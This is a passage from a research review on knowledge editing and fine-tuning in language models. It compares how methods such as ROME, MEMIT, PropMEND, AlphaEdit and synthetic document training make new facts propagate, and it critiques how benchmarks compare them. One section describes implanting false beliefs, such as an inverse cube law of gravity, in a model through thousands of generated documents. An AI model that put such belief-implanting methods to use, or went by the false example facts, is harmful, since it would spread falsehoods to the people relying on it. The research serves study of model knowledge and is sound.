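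The researchers also examined 200 wrong answers for each combination of method and model. After ROME edited LLaMA, 20.5% of the wrong answers were the old answer, 45% were non-answers such as "unknown", and 34.5% were other errors or unrelated text. So in most of these failures, the edit stopped the model from giving the old answer but didn't lead it to the right new one. When the fact was in the prompt instead, 11% of the wrong answers were the old answer and 71% were non-answers.

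Filtering the questions means that different methods are tested on different questions, and it can leave very few. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison that began with 100 edits to popular entities. Keeping only the facts that both versions of an editing method had changed successfully left nine logical generalisation cases for one model and eight for another.

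### Fine-tuning and editing on the same questions

Liu and colleagues dropped the filter and tested every method on the same questions, using 500 edits from RippleEdits and a Llama model with 1 billion weights. They also scored verbatim and non-verbatim questions separately. All the compositionality II and subject aliasing questions are verbatim, as are 55.2% of the logical generalisation questions and 11.7% of the compositionality I questions.

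| Method | Verbatim | Non-verbatim | Share of the in-context gain, non-verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 11.6% | 9.2% | – |
| Continued pretraining, all weights | 76.0% | 7.8% | −11% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% | 27% |
| MEND | 64.5% | 8.2% | −8% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% | 100% |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% | 100% |

Continued pretraining improved accuracy only on verbatim questions, and results on the two kinds of compositional question differed in the same way. Accuracy rose from 9.3% to 89.3% on compositionality II but fell from 11.0% to 10.4% on compositionality I.

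A high score on compositionality II isn't good evidence that the model chains facts. It may have linked Paisley Park Records to Prince and then to his new sibling, but it could also answer correctly by giving the trained name whenever a question concerns Prince or siblings. Its accuracy on non-verbatim specificity questions, which should have stayed the same, fell from 27.7% to 16.0%. This drop suggests that the training changed its answers too broadly.

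MEMIT's 12.7% is also hard to interpret, because MEMIT often seems to have failed to teach the fact at all. It scored only 17.0% on verbatim questions and 16.2% on subject aliasing, far below its 96.2% recall on MQuAKE. Without Cohen and colleagues' filter, MEMIT's score mixes failed edits with facts that the model learned but couldn't use.

### A cleaner test with invented subjects

The in-context gain on the non-verbatim RippleEdits questions was only 13.2 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the obscure entities in many questions. A model that has learned nothing about a person's siblings can't name them, even if it has correctly identified the person. Because the gain is so small, each point of accuracy changes a method's share of it by nearly 8 percentage points.

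The researchers built Controlled RippleEdit to avoid these problems. Each text connects an invented person or company to three well-known entities of the same type, such as the three countries in the text about Adam Jacobson. The questions ask for facts about one of those entities, such as its currency or capital, so the model has to supply the answer itself. Because the three entities are of the same type, the model must also pick the right one for each question.

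Liu and colleagues chose the 189 real entities and 38 relations in the final set by checking what a small Llama model could answer. Before the main test, they also trained the models on 500 direct questions about these known facts. The in-context gain on their Qwen model was 55.1 points, so one point of accuracy changes a method's share of that gain by less than 2 percentage points. The table gives accuracy on the combined questions for three models, with the share of the in-context gain in brackets.

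| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 8.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Continued pretraining, all weights | 12.0% (7%) | 18.1% (33%) | 18.4% (18%) |
| MEMIT | 16.0% (15%) | 12.8% (15%) | not tested |
| PropMEND | 64.0% (102%) | 76.7% (230%) | 69.9% (107%) |
| Text in the prompt | 63.1% | 38.1% | 66.1% |

On Qwen, MEMIT did better than continued pretraining, but on the smaller Llama model it did worse, so these results don't show that either approach is generally better at making facts propagate. Continued pretraining also lowered the Llama model's accuracy on direct questions about the known facts from 94.7% to 80.2%, while MEMIT left it almost unchanged at 94.4%.

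Controlled RippleEdit is a cleaner test of inference, but its subjects are invented, so the model holds no facts about them to change. The evidence on changed facts still comes from MQuAKE and RippleEdits.

### How PropMEND trains on inferences

PropMEND keeps MEND's basic design but trains the helper network on questions that require inference instead of rephrased ones. For each practice text, it works as follows.

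1. It computes the gradient of the ordinary next-token loss on the whole text, not just on an answer.
2. The helper network transforms this gradient, and PropMEND applies the result to a temporary copy of the model.
3. The edited copy answers P questions whose answers follow from the text. Training then adjusts the helper network to reduce the loss

L_e = −(1/P) Σᵢ log p_edited(aᵢ | qᵢ)

where aᵢ is the correct answer to question qᵢ. As in MEND, another term discourages changes to unrelated predictions. Once the helper network is trained, it needs only a new text, with no questions about it. PropMEND also changes more layers than MEND does by default.

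The practice questions account for nearly all of the improvement. Liu and colleagues showed this with a smaller version of PropMEND that edits five of Qwen's 28 layers. It scored 56.7% when they trained the helper network on inferences and 10.6% when they used paraphrases instead, slightly above the untouched model's 8.0%. Other changes lowered the score less, to 42.5% when they computed the loss on the answer alone and 41.2% when they edited the top five layers.

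The researchers tested PropMEND only on one edit at a time, and its helper network can be as large as the model it edits. In early trials, PropMEND also tended to make the model's longer answers worse.

### Learning to propagate or learning particular relations?

The people and companies in PropMEND's main test are new, but the test's real entities and relations also appear in the training texts. Liu and colleagues therefore built further tests with unfamiliar entities, unfamiliar relations, or both. They also trained a larger version, increasing the helper network from 163 million to 3.4 billion weights and the training set from 4,000 to 30,000 texts. These are the results for Qwen, again with the share of the in-context gain in brackets.

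| Test questions | Untouched model | Text in the prompt | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities and relations | 8.0% | 63.1% | 64.0% (102%) | 98.5% (164%) |
| New entities | 6.8% | 59.4% | 34.7% (53%) | 42.2% (67%) |
| New relations | 10.5% | 58.6% | 33.3% (47%) | 42.9% (67%) |
| Both new | 9.1% | 51.9% | 17.7% (20%) | 17.8% (20%) |

The 98.5% suggests that the helper network learned some of the answers during its training. Before any edit, Qwen correctly answered only 91.2% of the direct questions about familiar entities, such as "What is the currency of the United States?" After an edit by the larger PropMEND, it correctly answered 96.0%. A text about an invented person doesn't name the currency of the United States, so the extra knowledge probably came from the helper network. By a rough count, each familiar entity appeared nearly 80 times on average in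 the original 4,000 training texts, so the network had many chances to learn facts about it.

Memorised answers can't explain the whole result. The helper network wasn't trained on the answers for new entities, yet PropMEND raised accuracy on them from 6.8% to 34.7%. It also helped with new relations for familiar entities. When both were new, PropMEND reached 17.7% accuracy, compared with 11.2% for continued pretraining and 9.6% for MEMIT. The network seems to have learned something general about how to make facts usable, but much of its success depends on familiar material.

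The tiny improvement from 17.7% to 17.8% is weaker evidence against the method than it may seem, because the larger version's additional practice texts covered the same 31 relations and only seven relations were left for testing. More practice on the same relations didn't help with new ones, but this result doesn't show what would happen with hundreds of different relations.

*Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, 2026) offers some support for trying this. The researchers trained helper networks on facts from a database with 822 relations, then tested them on philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering, which they had left out of the training. The loss fell steadily as the networks grew. Doubling a network's width cut it by about 7% on questions written from templates, but by only 2.5% on rephrased questions. However,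 the study loads a large, fixed collection of facts into a model instead of editing them one at a time, and the loss combines simple recall with questions of up to four hops. The results therefore can't show that a wider range of relations would solve PropMEND's problem.

Liu and colleagues' tests also don't show whether the edited model takes the subject of a question into account. After an edit about Adam Jacobson, a model might answer "dollar" when asked for the currency of anyone's country of birth. The specificity questions wouldn't detect this, because they are about the United States itself and not about other people.

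A test of a different helper network shows that this can happen. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied SHINE, which turns a text directly into a LoRA addition for Qwen3 8B. The tests combined invented facts with real ones that the model could already recall. When SHINE supplied the first hop and the model had to supply the second, the model gave the right final answer in 0.25% of cases and stopped at the bridge entity in 97.00%. When the invented fact was in the prompt instead, the model gave the right final answer in 83.00% of cases.

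Even the model's success at naming bridge entities overstated what it had learned. Zheng and colleagues added a parallel chain with the same relations but different entities, then asked about one of the chains. The model gave the bridge entity from the correct chain 47.62% of the time and the one from the other chain 46.12% of the time. It had apparently learned to associate the relation with both new objects, while largely ignoring which subject the question named. PropMEND trains its helper network differently and may not have this fault, but finding out would require a similar test with two invented people.

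## Are the two families compared fairly?

Published comparisons of fine-tuning and targeted editing disagree so sharply that differences in method must explain part of the disagreement. On 3,000 chains from MQuAKE, Zhong and colleagues reported 1.5% accuracy after fine-tuning and 7.4% after ROME. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, reported 71.66% and 42.01%, respectively, on the same benchmark. They used a newer model, Llama 3 8B instead of GPT-J, but also fine-tuned it differently and used a more lenient test of success. Other comparisons differ in which questions they count and how much text each method receives.

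### Weak fine-tuning baselines

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer, under tight limits, on one short statement per fact. On Vicuna-7B, their second model, this taught only 21.7% of the changed facts, while ROME taught 99.7%. The fine-tuned model scored 0.5% on multi-hop questions, but that is almost no evidence about propagation because it had not learned most of the facts it needed.

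The stronger recipe from Gangadhar and Stratos, which matched MEMIT in 2024, needed much more training text. For each edit they added 15 copies of the statement with random words in front, plus 20 unedited facts, so 10,000 edits became 360,000 training statements. Training only layers 3 to 5 of GPT-J raised the combined score on CounterFact from 86.5 to 91.1, so training a small part of the network was not what had held fine-tuning back.

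The ranking also depended on the number of edits made at once. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 89.2 and their fine-tuning scored 83.1 when each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. With 10,000 edits in one model, fine-tuning scored 85.4 and ROME scored 50.4.

### What "Fine-tuning Done Right" changed

In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues identified several faults in the usual baselines. The most damaging was training on one fact at a time. Using FT-M, a baseline that trains the feed-forward part of one layer, they taught 1,000 zsRE facts to Llama 3 8B this way, in five groups of 200. At the end, the model recalled 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first, because later facts had overwritten earlier ones.

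Making repeated passes over all the facts fixed this. Overall recall rose from 75.3% to 99.7%, and accuracy on rephrased questions rose from 67.2% to 91.8%. For AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, recall rose from 3.8% to 90.5%.

A second fault was updating the weights after each fact, which made training unstable. Even with repeated passes, FT-M lowered the model's average score on five general benchmarks from 57.3% to 39.3%. Averaging the gradient over a batch of facts made this drop much smaller.

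Another baseline, FT-L, trained only on the last token of each answer, so it never taught the model how to begin a longer one. It recalled none of the facts on Llama, even with repeated passes. That result may understate how well FT-L works, because Yang and colleagues added an end-of-answer marker to every target. If the marker counted as the last token, FT-L never trained on the answer at all. This would explain why it also failed on CounterFact, where, according to *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 20,534 of 20,877 answers are a single token for Llama 3.

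Finally, Yang and colleagues questioned the practice of fine-tuning the same layers that editing methods use. They tried fine-tuning 160 locations in Llama 3 8B, with five choices of weights in each of 32 layers. Almost all gave near-perfect recall, but early layers were best for rephrased questions, while later layers did less damage to general abilities. Their final method, LocFT-BF, trains one feed-forward matrix in layer 22, using batches and repeated passes. The table compares its results after 3,000 zsRE edits with those of MEMIT, AlphaEdit and RLEdit, a newer method that uses a helper network.

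| Method | Taught questions | Rephrased questions | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | – | – | 57.3% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

Across three models and three datasets, LocFT-BF's recall was on average 33.7 points above that of the next best method. It also taught 100,000 facts to Qwen2.5 72B with 99.8% recall, but only 57.6% accuracy on rephrased questions. Its main weakness was on CounterFact's rephrased prompts, which put irrelevant text in front of the statement. On these, MEMIT beat it by 48.5% to 33.2% on Llama and by 40.9% to 11.8% on Qwen2.5 7B. LocFT-BF overtook MEMIT once its training data included similar prompts, which MEMIT already uses.

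This comparison may favour fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues used zsRE facts to search each model for a good location to fine-tune, but they kept the editing methods' published settings, except for batch size. AlphaEdit's recall on zsRE was 64.5% on Llama, 3.3% on Mistral 7B and 2.7% on Qwen2.5 7B. The method may be fragile, or it may have needed different settings for Mistral and Qwen.

The study tested recall, rephrased questions and general abilities, but it had no multi-hop questions and did not measure inference. It also replaced the usual specificity test with general benchmarks, which can miss damage close to the taught facts. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found this problem in unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge. All eight methods they tested did the most damage to topics near the removed one, although earlier reports had found little loss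 on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Fine-tuning on new facts may have different effects, but a stable benchmark average can't rule out similar damage.

Tuning the baseline does not always close the gap either. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares fine-tuning with MEMIT on LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The researchers tried several limits on how much fine-tuning could change the weights and kept the best. After 500 CounterFact edits, fine-tuning scored 99% on the taught prompts but 28% on rephrased ones, while MEMIT scored 91% and 56%. However, they adjusted only this limit and did not add extra training sentences, which were the main source of Gangadhar and Stratos's improvement on rephrased prompts.

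A stronger baseline can therefore change which family scores higher on recall, but better recall does not necessarily improve inference. In Liu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning all the weights taught the facts well but did not improve performance on non-verbatim questions.

### A likelier answer or a correct one

Suppose a model has learned that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and researchers change his birthplace to Japan. They then ask for the currency of the country he was born in. The model gives these invented probabilities:

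| Possible answer | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar (old answer) | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Yen (new answer) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Won | 0.05 | 0.50 |

This counts as a success in a probability comparison because "yen" is now more likely than "dollar", but as a failure in an exact-match test because the model answers "won". The update has suppressed the old answer without making the model produce the new one.

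Zhou and colleagues report 71.66% for fine-tuning on a probability comparison, but the same model scored 5.63% when its output had to match the new answer exactly. Before being taught the changed facts, the model scored 29.22% on the probability comparison, so ROME's 42.01% and AlphaEdit's 40.21% are only 11 to 13 points better than making no edit. Zhou and colleagues give exact-match scores only for versions of fine-tuning, so fine-tuning's large lead over ROME might not hold when the models have to produce the answer.

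The choice of measure also affects conclusions about how to fine-tune. Computing the loss on the answer alone, instead of the whole text, barely changed the probability score (from 71.66% to 71.27%), but exact match fell from 5.63% to 0.43%.

Exact match can be too strict, though. When asked where the biologist Kalevi Kull was born, a fine-tuned model in the same study answers "Florentia on May 16, 1952". This agrees with the invented text it learned from but isn't identical to the expected answer, "Florentia". Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the model write up to 20 tokens and accepting any known name for the right answer within them.

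MQuAKE also raises scores by counting a question as correct if the model answers any of three phrasings correctly. If a model had an independent 10% chance of answering each phrasing correctly, it would score 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Zhou and colleagues average over the phrasings instead, which is another reason their percentages aren't directly comparable with those from 2023.

For answers longer than one token, it also matters whether the model has to write the whole answer itself. Under teacher forcing, the test supplies the correct earlier tokens before scoring each later one. If the answer is "James Watt" and the model would have started with "Andrew", the test supplies "James" anyway and gives credit for predicting "Watt". In free generation, the model has to produce "James" itself. Yang and colleagues chose free generation because teacher forcing can overstate how well an edit works in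 practice.

A test with only one-token answers hides this difference and can also hide a real weakness of editing on longer answers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that MEMIT's success on Llama 3, measured by free generation, fell from 98% for one-token answers to 89% for four-token answers.

### Different questions for different methods

RippleEdits keeps only the edits that succeeded, and then only the questions whose background facts the model already knew. These filters remove a large share of the benchmark. For GPT-2 XL, an average of 853 of the 2,000 edits based on recent facts passed the first filter, and 29% of the questions remained. For GPT-3, 55% of the questions remained. Different models are therefore tested on different questions, and so are different methods when they succeed on different edits.

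This can reverse a ranking. In the invented example below, each of 100 edits has one inference question. Method A teaches only the 20 easy facts, while method B also teaches the 80 harder ones. With method A, the model answers none of the questions about the 80 facts it wasn't taught.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 20 easy edits | 10 | 12 |
| Correct on the 80 hard edits | 0 | 16 |
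| Score on each method's own successful edits | 50% | 28% |
| Score on edits that both methods taught | 50% | 60% |
| Score on all 100 edits | 10% | 28% |

Method B is better on both the shared edits and the full set, but the filter makes it look much worse because it keeps hard questions for method B that it leaves out for method A.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* shows a similar distortion in its test of 100 RippleEdits edits. Between 18 and 99 edits passed the first filter, depending on the model and method. On LLaDA, an adapted version of MEMIT taught 18 facts and scored 33% on logical generalisation, while an improved version taught 58 but scored only 14%. On the edits that both versions had taught, both scored 33%. The overlap was too small to show that the versions are equally good at inference, but the filter could account for the entire apparent drop.

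Dropping the filter, as Liu and colleagues did, makes failed edits look like failed inferences. Reporting recall along with the scores on shared edits and on all edits distinguishes failed edits from failed inferences.

MQuAKE avoids part of the problem because it tests every method on the same questions. However, Zhong and colleagues filtered its chains using GPT-J. Vicuna-7B, before editing, could recall every fact in only 62.4% of them. When researchers use MQuAKE with another model, as Zhou and colleagues did with Llama 3, some wrong answers may come from missing background knowledge.

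### How much each method receives

Zhou and colleagues also compared the families on short texts that each contain several facts about a person. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on the full text but gave AlphaEdit separate triples. They made these triples from the test questions, so AlphaEdit received exactly the facts being tested.

Even so, fine-tuning did better. On sentence-completion questions, its answers scored 51.8% for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 34.7% for AlphaEdit and 17.6% for the untouched model. The format may have hurt AlphaEdit, because triples about the same person have very similar keys and the method has to attach several values to nearly the same key. These questions test recall, so the result doesn't show that full texts produce better inference.

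Training on full texts also has a weakness, which Zhou and colleagues call context reliance. Fine-tuned models were much worse at recalling facts from late in a text than facts from the beginning, with word-overlap scores up to 56.0% lower. When the researchers put the earlier part of the text back in the prompt, without the answer, the probability of the right answer almost recovered. The model had learned the later facts but needed the surrounding text to retrieve them. A comparison that tests only facts from opening sentences would therefore overstate how well fine-tuning works.

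Their remedy, COIN, adds a loss that makes the model's predictions from the last few tokens match its predictions from the whole preceding text. It reduced the decline between the first and last facts from 41.8% to 22.9%.

Most methods use material beyond the fact itself, such as ROME's sample of Wikipedia text, MEND's practice edits or the extra statements in Gangadhar and Stratos's method. Synthetic document fine-tuning can use thousands of documents for a single fact.

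Extra text can also change what a test measures. Suppose one method receives only "Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S." and another receives a story in which he spends dollars as a child in his native country. A question about the currency of his native country then tests inference for the first method but may test only recall for the second.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair test of how well the two families make facts propagate would hold the following equal:

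1. Every method starts from the same model and teaches the same facts, with the same number of facts taught at once.
2. Every method starts from the same source text. The researchers report any extra sentences, practice edits or computing time, and check that the added text does not state the test answers.
3. Every method gets a similar amount of tuning, including the choice of layers, on facts that are not in the test.
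4. The researchers check the necessary background knowledge in the model they are testing, before any update, and then ask every method the same questions.
5. They report recall alongside inference, and give inference scores both for all the facts and for those that every method taught successfully.
6. Models generate their own answers under the same rules for length, alternative names, number of attempts and written reasoning. Verbatim and non-verbatim questions have separate scores.
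7. The untouched model and the in-context baseline face the same questions and scoring rules.
8. Specificity tests include facts close to the taught ones as well as general benchmarks, so that a method can't gain on inference by damaging nearby answers unnoticed.

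## Does training on many documents make a fact spread further?

A model trained on thousands of varied documents about a fact can use that fact in many situations where an edited model does not. It is less clear whether the model infers the fact's consequences itself, because the documents often mention those consequences and may teach them directly.

In synthetic document fine-tuning, one model writes many documents of different kinds that all treat a chosen fact as true, and another model trains on them as ordinary text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and prompting, using Llama 3.3 70B, a far larger model than those in most editing experiments.

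### Twenty-four false facts

The researchers taught the model 24 false facts, one at a time, at four levels of plausibility.

| Level | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the end of the model's training data | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 |
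| Events after the end of the model's training data | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

Each fact came with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true. The description gave background, supporting reasoning and possible implications. It could also answer questions that the fact alone leaves open, such as whether an inverse cube law of gravity would change the length of a year on Earth.

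All three methods started from this description. For prompting, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence claims and rewrote each as a change of object, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. For document training, a model listed types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, generated ideas for each type, then wrote and revised the documents. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

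### Three tests of indirect use

One of the egregious facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. The researchers tested whether the model would use it in three kinds of request:

- **Downstream tasks** ask for a piece of work that the fact affects, such as code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe.
- **Causal implications** ask about something the fact affects without mentioning the fact, such as temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries.
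- **Fermi estimates** ask for a rough calculation. A bakery's maintenance budget, for example, depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. The researchers left out responses that it found ambiguous.

Document training and prompting both led the model to use the false facts on all three tests, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. On downstream tasks, document training and prompting scored high at every level of plausibility except "egregious". Scores for events after the training data ends are harder to interpret, because the untouched model also tended to give answers that fitted the false version. The researchers had picked surprising real events, so a world without those events seemed more likely to the model.

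Plausibility also helped predict how well document training would work. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability Llama gave the false answer in multiple-choice questions. On most of their measures of how well training worked, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts.

Document training affected some answers that were only distantly related to the fact itself. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Yet when the researchers asked the same model to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. Models trained only on English documents gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

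### What the judge counts as use

These tests are often easier than asking for the currency of Adam Jacobson's native country, because the judge looks for specific details of the false story. On Fermi estimates, a response counts if it says that professional bakers use 450°F. If it reaches a higher maintenance budget without mentioning any such detail, the judge is told to mark it as ambiguous, and the score excludes it. The answer that counts is therefore often repeated verbatim from the training documents, where "450°F" appears throughout. The model has to recall the figure without a reminder, but it may not have to infer anything new from it.

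In another example, the false fact is that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked the models whether a master's degree in finance should include more psychology and neuroscience. The document-trained model recommended that it should, and cited a 2018 discovery, a brain-scan study and a hedge fund's 23% improvement in prediction. All three are made-up details from the original description of the false fact. The AlphaEdit model weighed both sides and mentioned none of them. The document-trained model may have inferred its recommendation from the false fact, but it recalled the supporting evidence.

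A Fermi estimate from the same set shows that a response can include the fact without the fact changing the result. The task was to estimate the annual tuition revenue of programmes that combine psychology and finance in the north-eastern United States. The prompted model's response included the false discovery and gave an estimate of $23 million, while the AlphaEdit model's response left it out and gave $23.4 million. Under the judge's rules, only the first response could count as using the fact, although the two estimates are almost the same. One example can't show how often this happens.

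Document training also made models mention the taught topic more often. After researchers taught a model false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, it cited those results when asked how the US drug regulator usually evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases. Slocum and colleagues treat such mentions as a side effect. They reduced them by mixing web text into the training data and by starting each document with a marker that they left out of the loss, so that the model learned to raise the topic mainly after the marker. These changes only slightly weakened the taught facts, but the final models still mentioned their topics somewhat more often than the untouched model did. In a test that rewards mentioning the fact, some of these extra mentions may count as successes.

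### What the controls settle

The document-trained model received about 20 million tokens on each fact, while AlphaEdit received a list of short statements. To test whether the amount of text explained the difference, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. At the lowest setting, they replaced the documents with paraphrases of the original description.

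Training on 40,000 rewordings of the same description was enough to teach the model the fact, and more varied documents made little difference when it was asked about the fact directly. But they greatly improved its results when it had to use the fact indirectly. This is good evidence that the amount of text alone can't explain the result.

The researchers also gave AlphaEdit several rewordings of each claim instead of one, and found no consistent improvement. AlphaEdit's main problem is therefore unlikely to be a lack of rewordings, though even the larger sets of edits fell far short of 20 million tokens of varied text.

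AlphaEdit often taught one part of a story without the rest. Short statements such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" lacked the context to link them to the other claims. Longer statements included that context, but then the key that AlphaEdit took from the subject's last token also contained information about the surrounding words. Its poor scores on indirect use therefore probably include many cases in which it never taught the fact properly, and those cases are weak evidence about how far a learned fact spreads.

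Other experiments narrow down what makes the documents effective:

- Documents worked better than plain explanatory text with the same total number of tokens.
- Invented conversations worked about as well as documents when the model trained on both sides of the conversation.
- Naming credible people and institutions made little difference, while agreement with the original description and direct statements of its content helped a lot.
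- Models usually began to give the false answers after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens.

The main uncertainty is why variety helps. Slocum and colleagues argue that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact broadly with what it has already learned. But varied documents also tend to state more of the fact's consequences. A recipe, an oven manual and a bakery safety guide would each describe different consequences of baking at 450°F. The paraphrase control keeps the number of documents the same, but not the number of consequences they state. A stronger control would use equally varied documents that mention the fact but none of its consequences.

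### New facts with no documents about them

A later experiment shows that a model can pass some of these tests without training on the fact being tested. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a prompt that stated its fact. They then put new false facts in the prompt and gave the model the same three kinds of request that Slocum and colleagues had used.

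For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3 8B, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact. On causal implications and Fermi estimates, the model with a new fact in its prompt used that fact nearly as often as a copy trained on documents about it. The exception was events after the end of the training data, where the prompted model did worse. They counted a response only if it used the fact without naming the prompt as its source.

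The model had seen no documents about the new facts, so it must have worked out how each one applied from the statement in its prompt. This makes it more plausible that Slocum and colleagues' document-trained models also worked out some consequences themselves, but it doesn't prove it, because using a fact in the prompt is easier than using one stored in the weights. The new facts also came from the same generator as the training facts, which may have made them easier to handle.

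Sutradhar and Roger found that models each trained on documents about a single fact lost the ability to tell real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river, even though their scores on three general benchmarks stayed about the same. The model trained on documents about thousands of facts kept most of this ability.

### Adding inferences that the model drew itself

Researchers can have a model draw inferences first and then train it on the results, rather than rely on training to make it draw them. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used nonsense words so that the model could not already have learned the answers.

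In one test, the model learned 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples. It then had to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. In another, each of 69 training examples gave two premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model had to pick the conclusion, "All troff are yomp", from six possible statements about troff and yomp.

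The researchers compared fine-tuning on these statements with putting them all in the prompt. Prompting was somewhat better on the reversed comparisons and much better on the syllogisms. Fine-tuning beat chance on the syllogisms, but some of them can be solved without logic. A model that has seen "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" just because the words are associated.

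The gap was widest on a set of invented celebrities from earlier research, where the model was given names followed by descriptions and then had to choose the name that matched a description. The model was almost always right when the whole set was in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it chose other names that it had been trained to produce at the end of a sentence.

Lampinen and colleagues then had a model expand the training data. It rephrased and reversed individual sentences. It also read each document alongside the rest of the training set and wrote out inferences that connected them. Fine-tuning on the expanded data improved results on all of these tests, and in many cases the fine-tuned model did better than a model given the original facts in its prompt.

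Expanding the data this way is useful for teaching a model because it needs no information from outside the training set. But it is weak evidence that facts spread by themselves. Once the expanded data include "glon are less dangerous than femp", a question about that comparison no longer tests whether the model can reverse the original one. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can store an inference after a model has drawn it in a prompt.

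The method also depends on what the model can already infer. In a larger test built around 110 invented categories, the training documents described some categories only by the broader category they belonged to, and the model had to infer their other properties. Putting the documents in the prompt hardly helped, and these questions stayed difficult after training on the expanded data.

The larger test gives weak evidence that facts can spread without this help. Ordinary fine-tuning produced some correct reversals there, although it had failed completely on the celebrities. The researchers suggest that related facts may also help the model reach the answer. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may assign a higher probability to "eagles are a type of bird" if its training also included the fact that eagles have wings. Varied documents about one fact could help in a similar way, by linking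 it to many related statements.

### Training on stories and multi-step questions

The most successful student model in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* learned from a teacher model that had a background story in its prompt when it answered multi-step questions. Qwen3 32B wrote these questions itself by combining each new fact with related facts it had already learned.

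The study's results on ReCoE, the set that includes counting and comparing, depend on whether the model is allowed to write out its reasoning. In the table, "answers" means the student was trained only on the teacher's final answers, and "reasoning" means it was also trained on the teacher's written reasoning.

| Method | Answering at once | Reasoning in writing first |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 25.1% | 10.9% |
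| MEMIT | 26.9% | 9.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 41.8% | 18.7% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 28.8% | 30.4% |
| Distillation on direct questions, answers | 65.5% | 62.5% |
| Distillation on direct questions, reasoning | – | 65.0% |
| Distillation on multi-step questions, answers | 78.9% | 73.6% |
| Distillation on multi-step questions, reasoning | – | 78.1% |

The best distilled student beat AlphaEdit by 37.1 percentage points when both answered immediately, and by 59.4 points when both wrote out their reasoning first. The student's 78.9% and AlphaEdit's 18.7% come from different conditions, so they are not directly comparable.

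Editing may look worse with written reasoning mainly because the edited models often failed to recall the new facts when they reasoned first. On FictBio, the study's set of realistic changes, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new fact 96.5% of the time when it answered immediately, but only 17.5% when it reasoned first. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-J, where writing out the steps helped the ROME-edited model. Qwen3 writes much longer reasoning, which gives it more chances to return to the old fact.

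The methods also received very different amounts of material. ReCoE has 3,263 changed facts, and the distilled student trained on about 26 questions for each, while the editing methods received only the facts themselves. The student trained on direct questions is a better comparison, because its teacher had the same stories and it received about as many questions per fact. When both students answered immediately, training on multi-step questions added 13.4 points on ReCoE. The student trained on direct questions already led AlphaEdit by 23.7 points, which was the larger part of the multi-step student's lead.

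The pattern reversed on MQuAKE-CF. Distillation on direct questions scored 18.4 points higher than AlphaEdit, and adding multi-step questions raised the score by another 53.0. One likely reason is that the training questions closely resemble the test. For the false fact that Martin Luther King Jr. is a citizen of Vietnam, they cover the capital, currency and official language of his country, and MQuAKE's chains often end in facts of this kind. The study removed training questions that did not depend on the new fact, but this does not remove questions that teach a consequence included in the test.

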